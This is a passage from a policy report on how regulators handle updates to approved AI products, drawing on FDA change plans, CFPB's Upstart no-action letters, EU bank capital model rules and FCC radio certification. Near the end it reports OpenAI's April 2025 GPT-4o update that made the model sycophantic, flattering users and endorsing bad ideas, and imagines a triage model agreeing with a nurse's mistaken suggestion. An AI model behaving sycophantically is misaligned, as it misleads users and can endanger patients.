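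The legal effect is harder to copy. Section 515C lets the FDA excuse a manufacturer from filing, and most sandbox authorities have no similar power. During the test, an authority can write the permitted changes into the sandbox plan. Afterwards, the options depend on the kind of approval. A regulator that issues a no-action letter can define the product it covers to include versions that pass the agreed tests. An EU sandbox cannot approve future changes itself, but the firm can include its plan for them in the technical documentation for its conformity assessment, and the authority can give its view of that plan in the exit report.

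If the approval has no legal connection to the plan, the firm should not present the plan as permission. The plan would still be useful evidence of what both sides considered a safe update when they had the test results.

A sandbox regulator should improve on American practice by requiring the firm to publish how it will monitor the product and what result will lead to action. The radiology summaries show that the public may learn nothing about either if publication is only recommended.

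### General models and new tools

The FDA's examples all involve fairly narrow outputs, such as an alarm, a ventilator setting or a mark on an image. A plan works best for these because the manufacturer can compare every version on the same cases. A plan can also cover a change of architecture, as it did when an update to Fibresolve added a new type of neural network. Both versions answered the same yes-or-no question, and the test set included a confirmed diagnosis for each patient.

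The triage assistant's urgency score is a number that the firm can check against the doctors' judgements, so a plan could cover retraining or limited edits to the prompt. Its written explanations are harder to cover because no list of test cases can include everything a language model might write. For example, two versions might give a patient the same score while one invents a symptom in the explanation. The firm could make a plan more practical by limiting explanations to a fixed format, such as the symptoms entered by the nurse and the guideline that applies.

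Replacing the whole foundation model is a larger change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) warns that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement". A firm that rents its model would also struggle to complete the protocol, because it doesn't know what data the supplier trained on or whether that data included the test cases. The FDA discussed the use of other companies' models in a 2026 paper on generative AI.

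A firm could set minimum specifications for a replacement language model, but its plan would still have to rely almost entirely on tests of the finished product. In one of the FDA's cases, the plan for software that analyses photographs of skin allows new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs equally well with them. That specification is useful because a camera's resolution and colour accuracy largely determine what it contributes to the result. A language model's score on a public test is a much weaker guide to how it will treat a nurse's note. The tests for a replacement model would also need to be much broader than the ones for yearly retraining, since a new model can fail in ways that the old one never did.

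New tools are easier to classify. If the triage assistant's record reader began working with another brand of hospital software and received the same fields, the change would resemble the skin software's new smartphones. A tool that orders blood tests would be a new function. In another of the FDA's cases, software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays learns to detect collapsed lungs from the same images, with the same accuracy. The manufacturer still has to file a new submission, because its plan covered only feeding tubes. The triage firm would have a weaker case for skipping one, because its plan measures urgency scores, and an assistant could score every patient correctly while ordering the wrong blood test.

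## How financial regulators handle changes to approved models

Financial regulators have tried three arrangements for models that change after approval. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had one lender report each significant change before making it. EU bank supervisors sort changes to banks' capital models by type and size, and only the most important need permission. Under model risk guidance in the United States and Britain, banks check changes themselves and supervisors inspect how well they do it.

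### Upstart's two letters

Upstart's online platform assesses personal loan applicants for banks. Its model uses education and employment history as well as credit records. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. A lender can also break the law unintentionally if its model puts a protected group at a disadvantage and a less discriminatory model would meet its business needs. In its 2020 application to the CFPB, Upstart argued that regulators had not settled which test results would count against an AI model, and that it needed a no-action letter until they did.

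In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter, telling Upstart that staff did not intend to recommend action under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over its model. The letter, signed by D'Angelo (2017), a senior CFPB official, covered the model only as Upstart had described it in its request and in a confidential compliance plan. Staff could revoke the letter if Upstart altered any material feature. Upstart also had to notify the bureau before considering new variables, according to LexBlog's *CFPB issues no action letter to alternative credit lending platform* (2017).

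The bureau's second no-action letter to Upstart, dated 30 November 2020, was to run for 36 months. It required Upstart to "notify the Bureau of significant changes to Upstart's model before implementation", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no action letter to Upstart* (2020). Upstart also had to test the model regularly for fairness and accuracy, and report changes in its customers and the model's performance. The full terms were in another confidential plan. The public conditions, as Consumer Finance Monitor lists them, require notice but do not mention consent. They also do not define "significant" or set a deadline for the bureau to respond.

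Both sides knew the model would keep changing. Upstart told the bureau that the current version used more than 800 variables and that it had released nine major versions and numerous minor ones since 2014. That is about one major version every eight months, a rate at which the second letter would have had to cover four or five of them.

### Eight weeks in 2022

On 13 April 2022 Upstart gave the CFPB notice that it planned to expand its model with many new variables, and staff asked for more time to review them. On 24 May the CFPB replaced the office that handled no-action letters, having concluded that the programme was ineffective. On 27 May, 44 days after its notice, Upstart asked the bureau to cut the term of its no-action letter from 36 months to 18, so that the letter would expire three days later. The bureau treated this as a request for termination and ended the letter on 8 June (Assas,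 2022, *Fintech Legal Report*).

Upstart told the bureau that credit markets were changing fast, that it had to change its model promptly, and that further urgent revisions were likely, according to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022). In a public statement, Upstart also pointed to the bureau's changing priorities and promised to keep testing every update before release. The argument about speed is serious, because a lender waiting for a review keeps making loans with a model it knows is out of date.

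The CFPB replied that it needed enough time to evaluate the changes rigorously. In its termination order, the bureau also stated that it had not done the analysis needed to decide whether Upstart's model complied with the Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor reports. Since the public might mistake the letter for an endorsement, the bureau would have had to examine the model and its changes more closely to keep the letter in force. It agreed with Upstart that such a review would prevent quick business decisions.

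Unlike the FDA, the CFPB therefore had no assessed version to compare with the new one. Its staff would probably have had to assess most of the existing model before judging what the new variables added, so part of the delay in 2022 came from work that nobody had done in 2017 or 2020.

The two sides also seem to have come to treat the published duty to notify as a stricter duty to wait. The CFPB described the termination as freeing Upstart from "CFPB review and approval". In 2025 it went further and wrote that, under the letter's terms, Upstart was supposed to apply for a modification before it substantially changed the model. A regulator can avoid this confusion by stating whether the firm may proceed after giving notice, how long it must wait, and what happens if the regulator has not answered by then.

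### How much the case proves about prior review

Upstart could leave because the letter was voluntary. It lost its protection against future CFPB action under the Act but could keep lending, and it no longer had a duty under the letter to give the CFPB notices, test results and monitoring reports. A device manufacturer cannot leave the FDA's review in this way. Most sandbox assurances are voluntary, like Upstart's letter, so if a regulator's conditions take too long to meet, firms may leave and no longer be bound by them.

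The case is weaker evidence that prior review is unworkable in general. The bureau was reorganising its innovation work during the same weeks and had publicly lost confidence in the programme, so the letter was becoming less useful to Upstart anyway. The review never finished, so no one established whether the new variables would have harmed borrowers. PYMNTS noted at the time that the termination did not imply the changes broke the law, and that the letter still protected Upstart's past conduct.

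A separate review of Upstart ran into the same problem. After the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns about the use of educational data, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) identified an alternative model that would probably have been workable and would have reduced the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. But Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax asked Upstart to apply the same method to its current model and to every later update, instead of recommending the outdated alternative.

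The method used to review Upstart's lending model could be applied to later versions, like the methods firms learn in the FCA's AI Live Testing, but only if the parties agreed on what counts as a pass. Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations of the monitor, Relman Colfax, but rejected its proposed alternative model, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart announce final monitorship report on AI* (2024). The review ended in an impasse after about three years. It had found lower approval rates for Black applicants, but no gaps in pricing and no evidence that any variable acted as a close substitute for race or another protected characteristic. Relman Colfax stressed that a gap in approvals does not by itself prove a violation.

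### No-action letters after Upstart

The CFPB let its no-action letter and sandbox policies expire on 30 September 2022 (ICBA, *CFPB ending no action letter sandbox policies*, 2022) and issued new ones in January 2025. Its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) cited Upstart's letter as one reason for stricter terms. Companies with similar models had no letter, and outside observers seemed to read Upstart's as an endorsement. The bureau would therefore no longer give a letter to one firm alone, and it banned recipients from advertising their letters.

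The new policy also changed the terms on updates:

- A letter would lapse automatically if the recipient materially changed its product so that it no longer fitted the description in the letter, unless the bureau had approved an amendment.
- The bureau expected to decide on an amendment within 30 days of telling the firm that its application was complete.
- The recipient had to report material changes to the information in its application, and any sign that the product was not performing as expected.
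- Each letter would expire after two years.

The 30-day target would have helped a firm like Upstart, which had waited 44 days without a decision. But the bureau decided when an application was complete, so it could delay the start of the 30 days by asking for more documents. The duty to report disappointing performance was an improvement because it applied even if the firm had changed nothing, so it could reveal drift.

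Under automatic lapse, a firm can lose its protection without knowing it. Suppose a lender adds a variable in March, considers it minor and tells nobody. In November the bureau concludes that the model stopped matching its description in March, so the lender has been unprotected for eight months. A narrow description makes this more likely, but a broad one ("a machine learning model for personal loans") would let the lender replace the whole model without losing the letter. A fair term would combine automatic lapse with a precise version record and a way for the firm to get a quick answer when it is unsure about a change.

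These terms were available only briefly, because the CFPB withdrew the policy on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but told staff not to rely on the documents while it reviewed them, according to Reg Report's *Acting CFPB head Vought rescinds 67 guidance documents issued since 2011* (2025). In December 2025, the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), a report to Congress by its audit office, still gave 12 May as the withdrawal's effective date. The withdrawal left lenders without a published CFPB procedure for obtaining or amending a letter. The bureau can still choose not to act against a firm, but a firm that wants terms on model changes would have to negotiate them from scratch.

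### Sorting changes to banks' capital models

EU bank supervisors approve models that change regularly, and they do not review every change before it takes effect. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses if borrowers fail to repay. Riskier loans require more capital. Some banks have permission to estimate the risk with their own models. The estimates feed into the risk-weighted exposure amount, and the minimum capital is 8% of that amount, before additions. A bank therefore saves money whenever a new model rates its loans as safer, which is why supervisors want to know about changes.

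Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to credit risk models into three groups. A change goes into a higher group if it reduces risk-weighted exposure by a set percentage or appears on a list of important kinds of change.

| What the bank must do | Reduction in risk-weighted exposure | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain permission first | At least 1.5% of the bank's total for credit risk, or at least 15% of the amount the model covers | Listed major changes, such as a new definition of default |
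| Notify the supervisor two months before | At least 5% of the amount the model covers | Listed changes of medium importance |
| Notify afterwards, at least once a year | Anything smaller | All other changes |

For example, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted credit exposure, €20 billion of it covered by its mortgage model, retrains that model. It runs the old and new versions on the same loans at the same date, so any difference comes from the model. If the new version gives €19.4 billion, the mortgage figure has fallen by 3% and the bank's total by 0.6%, so the bank can start using the model and report it in its yearly notice. At €18.6 billion, the falls are 7% and 1.4%, so the bank must give two months' notice. At €18.4 billion, the mortgage figure has fallen by 8%, well below the 15% threshold, but the bank needs permission because its total has fallen by 1.6%. This change would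 reduce its minimum capital by €128 million.

The regulation forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, and a bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the higher group. But if the mortgage bank made four unrelated updates, each reducing the figure by 4%, none would reach the 5% threshold, though together they would reduce the figure from €20 billion to just under €17 billion. A single change of that size, 15.1%, would have needed permission. The supervisor could discover the total reduction from the yearly notices, but only after the bank had put the models into use. A regulator that borrows this design should add the FDA's comparison with the last approved version.

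The percentages apply only to reductions, since the rules are meant to stop banks from holding too little capital. They also miss changes that leave the total unchanged, as could happen if a new model rated half of the borrowers as safer and the other half as riskier. The list of important kinds of change exists partly to catch such cases. The EU's 2024 reform of its bank capital law called for the detailed rules to be revised, so a bank should check these percentages against the text now in force.

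### Why harm to customers is harder to measure

The capital test works because everyone involved accepts the same number. The law defines risk-weighted exposure, the bank can calculate it from its existing loans before releasing a model change, and a supervisor can repeat the calculation. There is no equivalent formula for measuring harm to a borrower.

One common measure for lending is the adverse impact ratio, which divides a protected group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. Relman Colfax treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter, provided chance was an unlikely explanation. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.92. After an update it approves 60% and 53%. More Black applicants now get loans, but the ratio has fallen to 0.88. This update needs review under a rule based on the ratio but counts as an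 improvement under one based on the number of Black applicants refused. Choosing between these rules is partly a moral decision.

The data are also poorer. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot count how many it refused wrongly. US lenders often do not know an applicant's race, and Relman Colfax had to estimate it. Defaults take months or years to appear, and a firm like Upstart may have released another version by then. Even when the data are good, the parties may disagree about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. Upstart and its monitor reached an impasse over a similar question.

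A sandbox regulator can still use numerical thresholds, but it has to choose the measures for each product and set them before the first update. For a lending model, these might be the approval ratio for each large group and the error rate among approved borrowers. These measures don't cover everything that can go wrong, so the regulator also needs a list of changes that count as important regardless of the measured results, including the use of a new category of personal data.

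### Model risk guidance

Banks use many models that never affect their capital requirements, such as those for detecting fraud or choosing which customers to call. Supervisors do not approve these models individually. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on how banks should control them. It defined model risk as the possible harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused.

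Under SR 11-7, a bank keeps an inventory of its models and has each one validated, which means that people who did not build the model check that it works. Material changes go through validation again. The bank also monitors each model in use and reviews it at least once a year to decide whether the existing validation is still sufficient. The bank does not have to ask its supervisor before updating a model, or report the update, but examiners can read the records and criticise weak work.

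Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has similar principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23. Since May 2024 they have applied to banks that use internal models to calculate capital requirements. Each bank ranks its models by importance and complexity, then validates the higher-ranked ones more strictly and reviews them more often. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a language model that writes text. The 2011 American definition referred to quantitative estimates, so it fits a credit score much better than a chatbot's answer.

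The US banking agencies appear to have replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with guidance that excludes generative AI. A bank should confirm with its examiner which text applies to a particular product. A sandbox regulator that wants a language model revalidated after each material change should write that duty into the exit terms, because a reference to "applicable model risk guidance" might not cover the product. Singapore's financial regulator proposed broader guidelines in November 2025, which would cover generative AI and AI agents and include controls on changes.

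This kind of guidance is also written for institutions with enough staff to review their own models independently. A large bank can have one team build a model and another test it for faults, and supervisors visit it regularly. A start-up leaving a sandbox may have six engineers, all of whom worked on the product, and its regulator may have no plans to visit. The start-up's exit terms would have to require an outside validator for important changes or let the regulator run the tests itself.

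### Which design suits frequent small updates

Sorting changes into groups is the best of the three designs for a product that changes often. Individual prior review, as in the Upstart case, makes the regulator spend time on changes of every size unless "significant" is clearly defined. Validation by the firm alone is quick, but outsiders see the results late or never. Sorting lets minor updates go ahead at once and reserves the regulator's attention for the few that could do serious harm. It can also require the firm to validate every update as a minimum.

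The terms could be fairly short for a lender that retrains its credit model every month. The lender would go ahead with ordinary retraining runs after validation and list them in a quarterly report. It would give 30 days' notice before adding variables of a kind the regulator had already examined, and could proceed if it heard nothing. It would need permission to use a new kind of personal data, or to make any update that took a group's approval ratio below an agreed limit or too far below the tested version's.

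These terms would have let Upstart release minor versions without waiting. They might not have prevented the April 2022 dispute, because adding many new variables could reasonably count as a change that needs permission. For such changes, a regulator still needs a proper assessment of the original model, staff who can evaluate the new one, and a deadline the firm can plan around.

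## Software changes to approved radio and telecom equipment

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classifies changes to an approved radio mostly by their effect on what it transmits. A transmitter harms other people mainly by interfering with their signals, and engineers can measure the frequency and power that cause interference. This makes it easier to sort changes by importance than in lending, where a lender and its regulator must first agree on what to measure.

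### Three classes of change

Most radio transmitters need FCC certification before sale, based on test results the manufacturer submits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes in certificated equipment* governs later changes. If a software change has no effect on radio emissions, anyone may make it and nobody has to file anything. For example, a router company can redesign the page where customers set their passwords without telling the FCC. For other changes, the rule has three classes of "permissive change", which a manufacturer can make under its existing certification.

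| Class | What it covers | What the manufacturer files | When it may use the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Changes that do not worsen the characteristics reported for certification | Nothing | At once |
| II | Changes that worsen those characteristics, although the device still meets the legal minimum | Full information and test results for the affected characteristics | After an acknowledgement that the change is acceptable |
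| III | New software for a software-defined radio that takes its frequency range, maximum power or modulation type (how the signal carries data) outside the approved values, or alters the circumstances in which it transmits | A description, and test results showing that the radio complies with the new software, including the limits on human exposure | After the same acknowledgement; until then, the manufacturer may not load the software |

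Suppose a router's emissions outside its assigned frequencies are at 20% of the legal limit when the FCC certifies it, and the manufacturer later replaces a filter. If these emissions stay at 20% or fall, this is a Class I change. If the new filter raises them to 60%, the router is still legal but emits more than the manufacturer reported, so the change is Class II. If it raises them to 110%, the manufacturer cannot use the filter. Some hardware changes, such as a higher maximum power rating, need a new certification even if the device would stay within the limits.

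Changes are always compared with the approved version, as under the FDA's rule for medical devices, so a series of small losses cannot qualify as Class I changes.

The rule is less helpful for finding out which software a device is running. A permissive change must not alter the device's identification number, so two routers with the same number may run different software. The vehicle software identifier, by contrast, changes when a modification leads to a new or extended approval. The FCC (2001) proposed Class III partly to spare manufacturers from relabelling equipment whenever they loaded new software. An AI product can show its version on screen, so a regulator doesn't have that reason to let the number stay the same.

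### Keeping unapproved software off the radio

In a software-defined radio, new software can change the frequency range, modulation type or maximum power without changing the hardware. The FCC's *Software Defined Radios* (2001) explains that under the earlier rules, a manufacturer that changed any of these had to apply for a new approval and wait for it. The Class III procedure is simpler, but a manufacturer can use it only if it has made no Class II changes to the original device. This limits how far a radio can differ from the certified version without a new application.

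If software can change what a radio transmits, the approval also depends on who can load the software. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Software defined radios* (2005) requires manufacturers to take steps to ensure that a radio accepts only approved software, such as signing each release electronically or restricting downloads to authenticated users on a private network. The application for certification must describe these steps. The approved software must also prevent the user from operating the radio outside its approved frequencies and power.

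These duties also apply to a radio whose software the manufacturer expects others to modify, if the modifications could affect its main operating parameters. The manufacturer must give the FCC a flow diagram or high-level description of the software that controls those parameters. The rule does not require the source code.

An AI firm could use the same kind of signature for model weights, prompts and tool definitions, and prevent the product from starting if a file did not match the approved release. This would have stopped an unauthorised prompt edit like the one that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in May 2025, provided the person making the edit could not also sign releases. It would not stop a user from prompting the approved model to do something the firm had forbidden, because a language model has no limit on what it writes equivalent to the fixed power limit a radio can have.

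### A ban on changes that also stopped security patches

The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. In an order that took effect on 26 December 2025, the FCC (2025) clarified its ban on modifying previously approved equipment on the list and excluded such equipment from the permissive change procedure. The FCC had added foreign-made drones to the list four days earlier, and it added foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026.

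As a result, manufacturers could not legally release even security patches for drones and routers that people already owned. The FCC's engineering office waived the ban for drones on 21 January, 26 days after it took effect, and for routers on the day they joined the list. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended both waivers until at least January 2029. In July the FCC listed foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters, and issued a waiver for their updates the same day in its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026).

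The waivers cover software updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", such as those that fix vulnerabilities or keep a device compatible with new operating systems. Since May they have also covered Class II changes, but the manufacturer must still submit test results and wait for the acknowledgement. The waivers are a good model for emergency terms in an AI approval. A regulator that freezes a version should include the exception for repairs in the same document.

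Hardware needed a separate exception. AT&T told the FCC that its router suppliers faced unavoidable shortages of parts. The FCC's *Petition for Expedited Waiver of Sections 2.932(b) and 2.1043(b)* (2026) let the suppliers substitute memory modules and substrate materials for one year. The FCC relied on AT&T's assurances that the changes would not improve the routers, alter what they did or replace an American part with a foreign one. The permission was easy to check because it named two parts and an end date.

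The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order adopted in July, proposed to make the exception for software updates permanent. But it requires companies that the list identifies by name to get a full new certification for any modification, even to products that are not on the list. A regulator could likewise set stricter rules for some AI firms, for example by no longer allowing unreviewed updates from a firm that had concealed a change.

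### How the FCC tested the 6 GHz coordinators

The FCC has also approved a type of software that runs as an online service, called an automated frequency coordinator. In the 6 GHz band, Wi-Fi equipment shares frequencies with licensed microwave links and a few radio observatories, so higher-power Wi-Fi access points may use parts of the band only under a coordinator's control. The coordinator takes an access point's location, calculates how strong its signal would be at nearby licensed receivers, and returns the frequencies the access point may use and the maximum power on each.

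The FCC prescribes the calculation. The coordinator must assume that nothing blocks the signal for distances up to 30 metres, use a second model up to one kilometre, and use a third beyond that. The signal reaching a licensed receiver may be at most about a quarter as strong as the receiver's own background noise.

The FCC's *OET Announces Approval of Seven 6 GHz Band Automated Frequency Coordination Systems* (2024) describes how the first seven systems qualified. Their operators included Qualcomm, Sony and the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association. Each system had to pass a laboratory test and a public trial. Full approval came about 29 months after the call for proposals, according to a timeline from the IEEE (2024), an engineering association.

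Accredited laboratories tested each system by feeding it a standard set of inputs and comparing its answers with the expected ones. All seven systems passed. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which was also an applicant, had written the test plan, but it developed the inputs and expected answers with the Wireless Innovation Forum, which also represents users of the microwave links.

For the public trial, each operator put its system online for at least 45 days. Anyone could enter a location in the United States, see which frequencies and power levels the system would allow there, and challenge the result. People could submit challenges for another 15 days after the trial. The operator then had to publish a report explaining whether each challenge was valid and what it had done in response.

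The seven systems received 4,740 test locations and 784 challenges in all, about one challenge for every six locations. The challenges came from AT&T, the Electric Power Research Institute and FirstEnergy, an electricity company. Many were about the same points in different systems, so the number of distinct problems was much smaller.

Every system had given the expected answers in the laboratory, but some challenges still exposed faults. For example, certain coordinators would have let devices transmit offshore or outside US borders. Other challenges reflected reasonable differences in method. AT&T and the operators had used differently formatted versions of the same land-cover database, so one might treat a location as suburban and the other as rural. The FCC accepted both methods because the difference had no appreciable effect on the risk of interference.

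The operators corrected the faults, and the FCC approved the systems without retesting them. It considered the corrections straightforward and relied partly on the operators' assertions that they had made them. The approved versions therefore differed slightly from the tested ones. Skipping the retest was probably safe for a rule that blocks offshore locations, because such a rule is unlikely to affect answers for Chicago. It would be much riskier if an AI firm had corrected the fault by retraining its model.

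A public trial would suit some AI products. The triage firm could let doctors enter invented cases and dispute the urgency scores, which would probably uncover situations the test designers had missed. The FCC's experience also suggests that a regulator should invite organisations with something to lose, since all the challenges came from three such organisations. Patients' groups rarely have engineers to spare, so the regulator might have to pay for their help.

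### What a coordinator must do when its software changes

The FCC reasoned that test results might no longer hold once an operator modified its software. If a modification can change the frequencies or power levels that a coordinator allows, the operator must therefore file a public notice, and it must get the FCC's approval before implementing the change. The FCC may require new tests, depending on how significant and complex the change is.

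AT&T asked the FCC to exempt changes that the industry had agreed on through a body such as the Wireless Innovation Forum. The FCC refused because it could not delegate its responsibility for preventing interference, but it promised to give such agreements great weight. A sandbox regulator could treat industry standards for AI testing the same way.

These conditions are clearer than those in Upstart's no-action letter. The operator knows that it must wait for approval if a modification can affect the coordinator's answers. But the FCC set no deadline for its own reply, and even a tiny effect requires approval. Many software changes to a coordinator with fixed formulas don't affect its answers. Nearly every change to a language model or its prompt can alter some answer, so under the same wording a firm would have to submit almost all its updates to the regulator.

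The FCC also gave the seven operators two months to set up a process for handling interference complaints. Any operator that missed the deadline had to stop commercial operation. A complaint process is a useful exit term for AI because complaints can reveal harms that the tests missed, and a regulator can easily check whether the process exists.

The FCC later allowed operators to change the calculation itself. Its rules did not let coordinators account for signal loss through walls. In January 2025, Comsearch, one of the seven operators, asked for permission to do so, and the FCC granted it 113 days later in *Request for Waiver of Section 15.407(l)(1) of the Commission's Rules* (2025). Five other operators had received similar permission in December 2024. Comsearch may now assume that walls absorb up to three quarters of the signal's power, but only for access points whose certification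 restricts them to indoor use.

The order required the coordinator to be able to identify indoor devices from their FCC identification number and equipment class, but it did not require a new laboratory test or public trial. Comsearch's system does this by consulting the FCC's database of certified equipment. Hospitals could use a similar database for AI products. Before the triage assistant connected to patient records, the hospital's software could check whether the regulator had approved that version for that use.

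### Telecom sandboxes

Telecom sandbox rules cover the test more closely than later versions of the product. India's Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the central government create sandboxes, where firms can test new products, services, processes and business models live with a limited set of users for a specified period, with some relaxations from the Act. The Act's definition of a sandbox limits users and time but does not mention versions, and the Act leaves the detailed terms to later rules. In April 2024 the country's telecom regulator recommended that permission to test last up to 12 months.

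Colombia's communications regulator created its sandbox in 2020, with separate phases for application, evaluation, experimentation and exit. The exit phase is a good time for the regulator to record the tested version and settle terms for updates. As with EU AI sandboxes, a firm that wants to keep selling its product after exit must comply with the ordinary rules for its sector. The FCC's conditions on coordinators are therefore a better model for terms on software changes than the sandbox laws are.

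### Which AI properties have measurable limits

The FCC can judge a change to a radio without knowing how the software works, because its rules define what to measure and how much is allowed. A laboratory can also set a transmitter to full power and measure its strongest signal. It can't find a language model's worst answer this way, because nobody knows which of the countless possible inputs will produce it. Some other properties of an AI system can be tested more like radio power.

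| Property | Can a regulator set a limit and test it? |
|---|---|
| Actions the system can take | Yes, if ordinary software outside the model controls permissions; a tester can attempt each forbidden action |
| Spending, or number of messages sent | Yes, with a fixed cap outside the model |
| Response time | Yes, for example 99% of answers within 20 seconds under a stated load |
| Error rate where experts agree on the answers | Partly; the result applies only to cases like those in the sample |
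| Differences in error rates between groups | Partly; small groups give rough estimates, and people disagree about which measure is fair |
| Accuracy of free text | Only for narrow formats; graders may disagree about what counts as an error |
| Resistance to manipulation | No general limit; a test covers only the attacks that the testers try |

A firm can make its approval last longer by enforcing as many limits as possible outside the model. In the triage assistant, the hospital's server could block any attempt to cancel an alert. A simple rule could also alert the doctor whenever a patient's blood oxygen fell below a set level, whatever urgency score the model gave. Retraining the model would not affect either safeguard, so the firm could keep its evidence for both as long as their code, inputs and connections stayed the same, though it would still have to test the model's urgency scores.

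A regulator could apply the distinction between Class I and Class II changes to the system's scores. The tested version escalated 94% of urgent cases, and the regulator might set a minimum of 92%. The firm could release an update without filing if it scored 94% or more. If the update scored between 92% and 94%, the firm would have to submit the results and wait before releasing it. The firm could not release an update that scored below 92%. The regulator would need a similar pair of figures for false alarms. It would also have to allow for chance, because the same system could easily score 93% on one sample of 1,000 urgent cases and 95% on another.

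A limit can be precise and still be wrong. The Electric Power Research Institute argued in its challenges that the prescribed calculation underestimated interference. It pointed to a sudden jump of about 20 decibels, a factor of 100 in power, in the coordinators' results at one kilometre, where the calculation switches from the second model to the third. The institute also argued that several access points could together cause harmful interference even if each stayed within its limit. The FCC replied that the coordinators had followed the rules, and that changing the rules would need a separate proceeding.

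That answer was fair to the operators, but it did not settle whether the institute was right about interference. An AI firm that passed an agreed test would have the same defence if the test turned out to miss a serious harm. Exit terms should therefore let the regulator replace a faulty test for future versions. If the harm is serious, they should also let the regulator require the firm to run the new test on the version already in use.

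Radio certifications also last longer than an AI approval should. They remain valid indefinitely unless the holder gives them up, the FCC withdraws them or a new rule affects them. In its July 2026 order, the FCC asked whether they should expire, perhaps after ten years. The deadline for comments was 8 September, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). An indefinite term is defensible for a radio because its power limit means the same thing ten years later. The triage assistant's 94% depends on the mix of patients who come to the hospital, and that mix could change a lot within a year.

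## When a supplier changes the underlying model

A firm that rents its foundation model often cannot choose when the model changes, unlike a radio manufacturer, which decides when its devices receive new software. The supplier can change or withdraw the model even if the firm keeps its own prompt, tools and settings exactly as they were in the test. The firm is still responsible for the product, and it may learn of the change from a notice, its own tests or a complaint.

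### Version names and retirement dates

If a product calls its model by an alias, the product switches to a new version as soon as the supplier redirects the alias, and the firm's change log doesn't record the switch. Using a fixed, dated model ID prevents this, though the supplier can still change the filters and routing around the model.

A fixed version also lasts only until the supplier retires it. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's published policy promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model. Requests to the model would fail once it was retired. OpenAI gave about three months' notice for GPT-4.5, which it released to developers as a preview on 27 February 2025 and switched off on 14 July. A firm that began a six-month sandbox test on GPT-4.5 in March would have lost the model before the test ended, though suppliers promise less for previews than for regular releases.

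Sixty days is a short time to replace the model in an approved product. Suppose the triage firm needs three weeks to adapt its prompt to the new model and three more to run its tests and have doctors review the disputed cases. That leaves the regulator 18 days, whereas the FDA's target for a 510(k) decision is 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the applicant. The firm should therefore start testing a likely replacement when the supplier releases it, long before any retirement notice.

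A product's update setting can determine what happens on the retirement date. Microsoft's Azure cloud has let customers choose whether a product built on an OpenAI model moves to each new default version, moves only when its current version expires, or never moves automatically. A product set never to move stops working on the retirement date, while one set to move on expiry keeps working, but on a model the firm may not have tested. For the triage assistant, an outage is probably safer than an untested model, since nurses can decide without the assistant. The version record should include this setting.

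In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise might help an investigator who needs to rerun an old model, but it gives customers no right to keep using one. A firm that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself can keep using the same version indefinitely, but it has to pay for the computers and find and fix security flaws without the supplier's help.

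### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A supplier's tests can miss a serious fault, as OpenAI's did when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon found that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what had gone wrong in two posts, on 29 April and 2 May.

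Before release, OpenAI had run automated evaluations, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluations looked good and the trial users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a correct one, which may also be why the user trial didn't reveal the problem.

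Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A firm that tested its product once a month could have missed the whole episode. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle changes, to treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a release, and to add tests for sycophancy.

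OpenAI was both the supplier and the product maker here, so it could reverse the update itself. A firm that used a moving alias would have had to wait for OpenAI or switch to a dated version, which its product might never have used. The triage firm's tests could also have missed the fault. If a nurse wrote "probably just anxiety" beside a patient's chest pain, a sycophantic model might agree and lower the urgency score. The firm's 3,000 test cases would reveal this only if some of them included a mistaken suggestion from the nurse.

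### The FDA's discussion paper

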